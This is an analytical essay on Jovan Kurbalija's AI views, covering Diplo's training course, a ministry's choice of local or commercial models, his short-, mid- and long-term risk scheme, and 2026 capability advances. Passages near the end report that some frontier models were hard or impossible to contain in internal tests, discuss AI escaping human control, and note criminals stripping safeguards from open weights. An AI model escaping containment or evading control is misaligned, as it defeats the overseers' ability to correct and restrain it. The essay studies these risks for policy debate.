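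Diplo teaches this approach through its AI Apprenticeship. Kurbalija prefers it to courses on AI ethics, a field where he counts more than 1,200 sets of guidelines. The autumn 2025 edition, described in Diplo's *AI Apprenticeship online course*, cost €990 and took four to six hours a week for eight weeks. In each two-week module, participants spent one week on theory and the next building an AI assistant on a subject they knew. They wrote its instructions, gathered its source material, and saw how its answers changed when they altered either. A later version, listed under the same title, has four modules and spends more time on preparing documents so that an assistant can find the right passage.

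Diplo ran a course for 40 participants in late 2024. It held three more in 2025, including one for Geneva's international organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI apprenticeships and short courses advance online learning*. The method suits officials who have to buy or regulate AI, because those who have seen their own chatbot invent a treaty article will probably check the next one it cites. It teaches less about how companies train the underlying large models, because an eight-week course can't reproduce that training.

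### A small foreign ministry chooses a model

A foreign ministry with 150 staff might want AI to summarise meetings, draft cables and search 30 years of its reporting. It could subscribe to a leading commercial model or run an open one on its own server.

Control is the best reason for a ministry to run its own model. Its archive contains candid judgements about other governments, and with a local model none of it has to leave the building. The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the magazine of the American diplomats' association, warns that relying on private AI infrastructure raises difficult questions about who looks after diplomatic reporting. The ministry also can't lose a local model because a company raises its price or a foreign government orders the company to cut off a customer. The ministry wouldn't control everything, though, because a Chinese or American model it downloads also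 comes with whatever the makers taught it to emphasise or avoid.

Kurbalija calls bottom-up AI "financially affordable", and a Digital Watch report on a Diplo event described one participant's suggestion of an in-house model as technically easy and cheap. But a local system may cost more than a subscription. Suppose a subscription for 150 people costs €30 per person per month, or €54,000 a year. A €60,000 server that lasts four years costs only €15,000 a year, but an engineer to maintain and secure it might cost another €70,000 a year. On these assumptions, the local system costs over 50% more, almost entirely because of the engineer. Several small ministries could share an engineer, but they would have to trust each other with their diplomatic cables.

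The ministry would also give up some capability. The best open models are some months behind the strongest commercial ones, and the largest need more hardware than this ministry has, so it would run a smaller, weaker model. That hardly matters for summarising a routine committee meeting, but it could matter a lot in a trade negotiation if the other side's model finds a loophole on page 300 of the draft that the ministry's misses.

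Kurbalija argues that most users don't need the strongest model, and that organised knowledge and trained staff now add more than extra computing power. His forecast that language models have reached a plateau is a much riskier claim, but the point about organised knowledge doesn't depend on it. A weaker model with the ministry's full record of a border dispute may well write a better brief than a stronger one with only newspaper coverage.

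The ministry could use the commercial model for public UN documents and the local one for cables. This would cost more than using either alone, but the ministry could keep its annotated archive, which Kurbalija most wants it to keep, in a standard format that works with both. It could then change models when a better one came out.

Open models also raise a problem outside the ministry. Once weights are published, as with the Swiss model Apertus, nobody can recall them if criminals strip out the safeguards. Kurbalija doesn't address this in his op-ed. He claims that many fears about AI, even those about human survival, will become "less prominent" when people own their AI. Wider ownership helps against the concentration of power, but it does nothing to stop an owner who uses AI for fraud or bomb-making. Making developers legally responsible, as he proposes elsewhere, might make them more careful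 before release.

This objection becomes stronger as open models improve. A small model that summarises committee meetings is of little use to a terrorist, but an open model as capable as the best commercial ones would be useful to both the ministry and the terrorist. Kurbalija could reasonably defend the small models his programme needs without defending the release of every powerful one, but he praises open source broadly without making this distinction.

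### Rousseau, Borges and the spirit of Geneva

Kurbalija often presents his ideas as part of a Geneva tradition, which he calls "EspriTech de Genève". The Geneva Internet Platform's *Historical and Philosophical Tour* collects extracts from his essays, several written for anniversaries, on writers and scientists who lived in the city. At the 2024 workshop he wanted to go beyond Geneva and bring in Arab, Confucian, Buddhist and African philosophy.

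Some of the links are thin. The tour suggests that the naturalist Charles Bonnet's work on the mathematical arrangement of leaves might inspire a formula for dealing with AI, but doesn't explain what the formula would do. It also credits the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure with laying the basis for modern AI, and names Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence as the link between the two, though Turing doesn't cite Saussure. Mary Shelley, who began *Frankenstein* in a villa in Geneva, appears mainly as someone who asked how far science should go. Her novel has a more specific lesson that would suit Kurbalija's views on liability, since Victor Frankenstein makes a creature, abandons it, and leaves others to suffer the consequences.

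Jorge Luis Borges, the Argentine writer who died in Geneva, is more helpful. His story "The Library of Babel" imagines a library of every possible book, which must contain the truth but gives readers almost no chance of finding it. Kurbalija applied this to the internet, and it fits AI even better, now that text is so easy to generate. The story also helps explain one of his better practical suggestions. In the January webinar, he said that people used to visit Diplo's website to find information, but now come to check what a chatbot has told them. He wants Geneva's international organisations to verify the world's information in the same way.

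Rousseau, who was born in Geneva in 1712, adds the most to this approach, though his ideas do not fit it easily. In a 2012 essay on what Rousseau would advise internet leaders, Kurbalija wrote that the core of a social contract is citizens' active participation in debate and decisions. Rousseau had small societies like Geneva in mind, and Kurbalija thought he would worry about a contract among two billion internet users. In 2019, the humAInism project proposed using neural networks to suggest the terms of a social contract. By the standard of the 2012 essay, an AI draft could at most give citizens something to debate, but the plan was for social scientists to discuss it.

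## Where does Kurbalija stand on AI risk, and do his arguments hold up?

Jovan Kurbalija accepts that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but he thinks extinction risk gets too much attention compared with lost jobs, fake videos and the power of a few companies. His case for dealing with present harms is sound, but he is less convincing when he treats loss of control over AI as a distant problem. In January 2026 he said language models were reaching a plateau, but they improved very quickly over the following months.

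### Three kinds of risk

Kurbalija set out his view of AI risk in the blog post *How can we deal with AI risks?* in November 2023, a week after the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He sorts risks by how soon they might arrive and how well people understand them, using labels that Donald Rumsfeld made famous as US defence secretary. eTrade for all has reprinted the post.

| Risk | Label | Examples | Remedies |
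|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | "Known knowns" | Job losses, fake texts and videos, misuse of AI in education, threats to data and intellectual property, loss of human agency, new cybersecurity threats | Existing regulation, with more concerted effort |
| Mid-term | "Known unknowns" | A few big companies controlling AI knowledge, and through it business and politics, within 5 to 10 years | Antitrust and competition law, protection of data and intellectual property |
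| Long-term | "Unknown unknowns" | AI changing "from servant to master" and endangering human survival | Scenario building and the precautionary principle, as in climate policy |

The precautionary principle means acting against a serious danger before the evidence is conclusive. Kurbalija calls the long-term risks "scary sci-fi stuff", but he also calls them a major challenge for governance and wants governments to address all three kinds of risk. He complains that the most dramatic kind dominates public debate.

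By January 2026 he sounded more impatient. When the moderator of his forecast webinar relayed a question about superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence), Kurbalija called the discussion "not important" and compared it to distracting a crying baby. He was "a bit skeptical" about superintelligence and said he didn't know whether there would be an extinction risk. He still wanted to keep it "on the radar", according to Digital Watch's transcript, so his basic position had not changed.

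Kurbalija put more emphasis on ownership in 2026. He said the main issue is whether the people who own and develop AI will rule everyone else. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) similarly argues that technology leaders present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. That is a good reason to examine their motives, but their warnings could be true even if their companies profit from them.

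### What did governments agree at Bletchley?

Kurbalija cited the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to at the summit, as an example of misplaced attention. He wrote that it focused heavily on long-term risks, mentioned short-term ones "only in passing" and left out mid-term ones.

He is right about the mid-term risks, as he defines them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) contains nothing about monopolies or competition. He also has a point about emphasis, because its closing agenda covers only "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The governments promised to build shared evidence about these models, develop safety tests and support an international research network.

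But the governments gave present harms a full paragraph, which covers human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content, and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". The paragraph has no work plan attached, so a critic could fairly say it commits the governments to little.

Kurbalija makes a bigger mistake in describing the frontier risks as long-term. The Declaration's strongest phrase is "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and the word "extinction" doesn't appear in it. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and Kurbalija's own list of short-term risks includes new cybersecurity threats and mass-produced fakes.

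The concern about cybersecurity soon became pressing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models, according to Bilge's *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI. "Critical" is the most dangerous rating in OpenAI's safety framework.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

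Kurbalija's worry was common in 2023. The essay *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (May 2023) asked whether extinction was as pressing as war or climate change, and warned that the rules AI leaders were proposing would entrench their own power.

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, later tested whether such talk makes people worry less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences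 in writing would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated outcomes such as catastrophe or bias. Depending on the study, they judged how capable AI was of causing an outcome, how likely that outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 rise was statistically uncertain. Respondents thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

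One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and the larger third study didn't find one. The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of Kurbalija's claim, at least for people who read a few headlines once.

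The experiments can't show what happens inside a government. A survey participant can worry about both kinds of risk without having to choose between them, but a minister with ten AI officials who assigns six to testing frontier models has only four left for discrimination in hiring. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open the effect on agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention.

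The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch has tried to fill that gap with *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Loi, Müller and Spielkamp hold almost exactly the same position as Kurbalija. They take long-term risks seriously but object to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives. They point out that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions. Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme also placed a fellow with US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

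This shows that people worried about extinction have money and access. It doesn't show that present harms got less money or attention as a result, because the same donors might not have spent the $336 million on victims of biased software. To show that, a researcher would have to find rules or budgets for present harms that officials dropped in favour of work on extinction risk.

Loi and colleagues also criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, no present injustice can seem as important. This is a strong objection to longtermism, but a weaker one to concern about extinction. Even counting only people alive today, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people averages out to 80 million deaths. The 1% is only a guess, as Loi and colleagues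 would point out, but governments also prepare for nuclear war without a measured probability.

Their best argument is that risks connect. Human rights abuses can weaken democracy, which makes cooperation harder and leaves countries less able to deal with a threat to everyone's survival. Kurbalija mentions an "interplay" between his three kinds of risk but doesn't develop it. Developing it would give him a reason to work on present harms that even someone mainly worried about extinction could accept.

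Timing is also a problem. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that worries about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that by 2025 and 2026 AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions. He has an interest in the subject as Anthropic's chief executive, but others noticed the same change. In March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described how people had moved on. The subject returned in September, when a post by Jacob Coxon passed 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compared this with 6.1 million views for a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024.

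In a January 2026 webinar, Kurbalija complained about extinction talk, though there was less of it than before. He also said that governments were getting worse at protecting citizens' digital interests. If extinction talk had been the main obstacle, governments should have been doing better as that talk declined. The power of the companies, which he also blames, is a more likely explanation.

His emphasis on present harms may still be politically effective. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the public responds more to threats to jobs, relationships and mental health than to warnings of extinction. Campaigners who want strict rules for the most powerful models might therefore win more support by talking about jobs.

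### Is loss of control an "unknown unknown"?

An unknown unknown is a danger that nobody has thought of. Novelists and scientists have discussed AI escaping human control for decades, and Kurbalija describes it in his own post. By his own scheme, it is a known unknown, because people can state the problem but don't know how likely it is or when it might happen.

Kurbalija's label affects what governments can do. They can only build general resilience, such as spare hospital capacity, against a danger nobody has imagined. If they can name the danger, they can also test for it, decide in advance which results should stop a release, and rehearse their response. His remedies are better than the label, because one of them, scenario building, only works for dangers that somebody can describe.

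The label "long-term" now looks doubtful as well. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported on internal debates at the two companies in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain during internal tests, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of the report for the technology news site Paktechstan.

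Company leaders have expressed a similar concern. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement on AI systems that automate AI research. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and senior figures at OpenAI and Google. They see "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

None of this proves that extinction is near. The Axios sources are anonymous, and a model that breaks out of a test is far less capable than one that can defeat every attempt to shut it down. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who considers superintelligence a fairy tale, expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" in the near future. But even on Kurbalija's list, cyber mayhem would be a short-term harm. His scheme gives each risk a single date, which makes it hard to see that loss of control can begin as a security problem and become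 more dangerous as models improve.

The Axios report also supports one of Kurbalija's concerns. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products or stop training stronger models. If a company kept its best model to itself, the public might be safer from misuse, but the company would have a tool that its customers, most rivals and most governments lacked, which would bring his mid-term risk closer. Choosing between these risks is a good example of the "complex and delicate trade-offs" he predicted in his 2023 post.

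### How did his technical forecasts turn out?

Kurbalija's forecast of a plateau failed. He told the January 2026 webinar that more Nvidia chips wouldn't produce better answers and that the models were "not getting substantively better". The evaluator METR tracks models' "time horizons", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the horizon at about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. METR estimates that horizons on its mostly software-related tasks double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

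Mathematics advanced just as fast. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about which problems are hard for computers. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

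These gains contradict Kurbalija's claim that the models had stopped getting much better, even if new training methods, rather than extra chips, produced some of them. The writer Benjamin Todd found in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that most forecasters had also expected too little progress. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

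His forecast about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions, was also mostly wrong. He expected "some good applications" but no critical development, because organisations are slow to change. But consumers moved much faster, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). In December OpenAI opened its own agents, which can send email and make purchases, to subscribers paying $20 a month.

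He was more accurate about organisations. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit had stayed at 37%.

It is still unclear whether AI has become a commodity, as Kurbalija argues. He is right about simple tasks such as summarising a meeting, for which an official can choose among many cheap models. But models differ more on difficult work. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) that Amazon's downloadable model Ergo passed 65% of tasks on the company's coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. Ergo cost a tenth as much, but a buyer who needs the higher pass rate can't treat the two as interchangeable.

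Kurbalija expected "many small bursts" in the investment bubble but no general crash, and that forecast had held as of early December 2026. Character.AI, a companion service once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October, and a buyer later won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million.

His reasoning was less convincing than the forecast. He said the bubble was "too big to burst" because its collapse could bring down the global economy, but the 2008 crisis, which he mentioned himself, happened even though it did enormous damage to the global economy. He also thought language models were too limited to justify the spending on data centres. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. That revenue weakens the case against the investment, though it doesn't prove the investment will pay off.

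### How much of his view depends on the forecasts?

Most of Kurbalija's concerns still hold even though the forecasts failed. Students can use even a mediocre chatbot to avoid learning to write, and a better one makes this more tempting. His fear of rule by AI's owners also becomes more serious if their AI is more powerful.

His order of priorities depends much more on the forecasts. If language models had stopped improving, governments could have dealt with present harms first and returned to loss of control later. If METR's trend continues, they have much less time. The Global Dialogue meets only once a year, and the length of task a model can handle would grow about tenfold between sessions.

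The spread of agents also makes delay riskier. A person has to carry out a harmful plan written by a chatbot, but an agent with access to email and a bank account may be able to take the first steps itself.

Others in International Geneva give more weight to the risk of catastrophe than Kurbalija does. On 6 July 2026, the day the Global Dialogue opened, Thomas Greminger (2026), director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, helped launch a report on a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. He told the audience that AI "poses existential risks for the future of humanity".

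*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2026 student research report by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, examines what diplomats could do about such risks. The experts surveyed and interviewed for it considered catastrophic risk serious and urgent. They ranked military use as the most severe danger, followed by broad damage to society, such as economic disruption and disinformation. Expert opinion can't establish how likely any of this is, but it shows that concern about catastrophe extends well beyond rogue superintelligence.

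The students' findings partly support Kurbalija. The experts usually linked catastrophic risks to weak governance, and rated companies lowest of all the groups involved, largely because of their profit motive and lack of transparency. But Ebner and colleagues want work on catastrophic risk to start now, through informal diplomacy that brings in researchers, companies and civil society. They cite Diplo when they define the term.

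They think countries could soon cooperate on training, shared categories of risk and incident reporting, none of which requires companies to reveal sensitive technical details. Incident reporting would also suit Kurbalija's priorities. A hospital whose AI system recommended a dangerous dose and a laboratory whose model escaped from a test could report to the same body, without officials first having to decide whether the risk was short-term or long-term.
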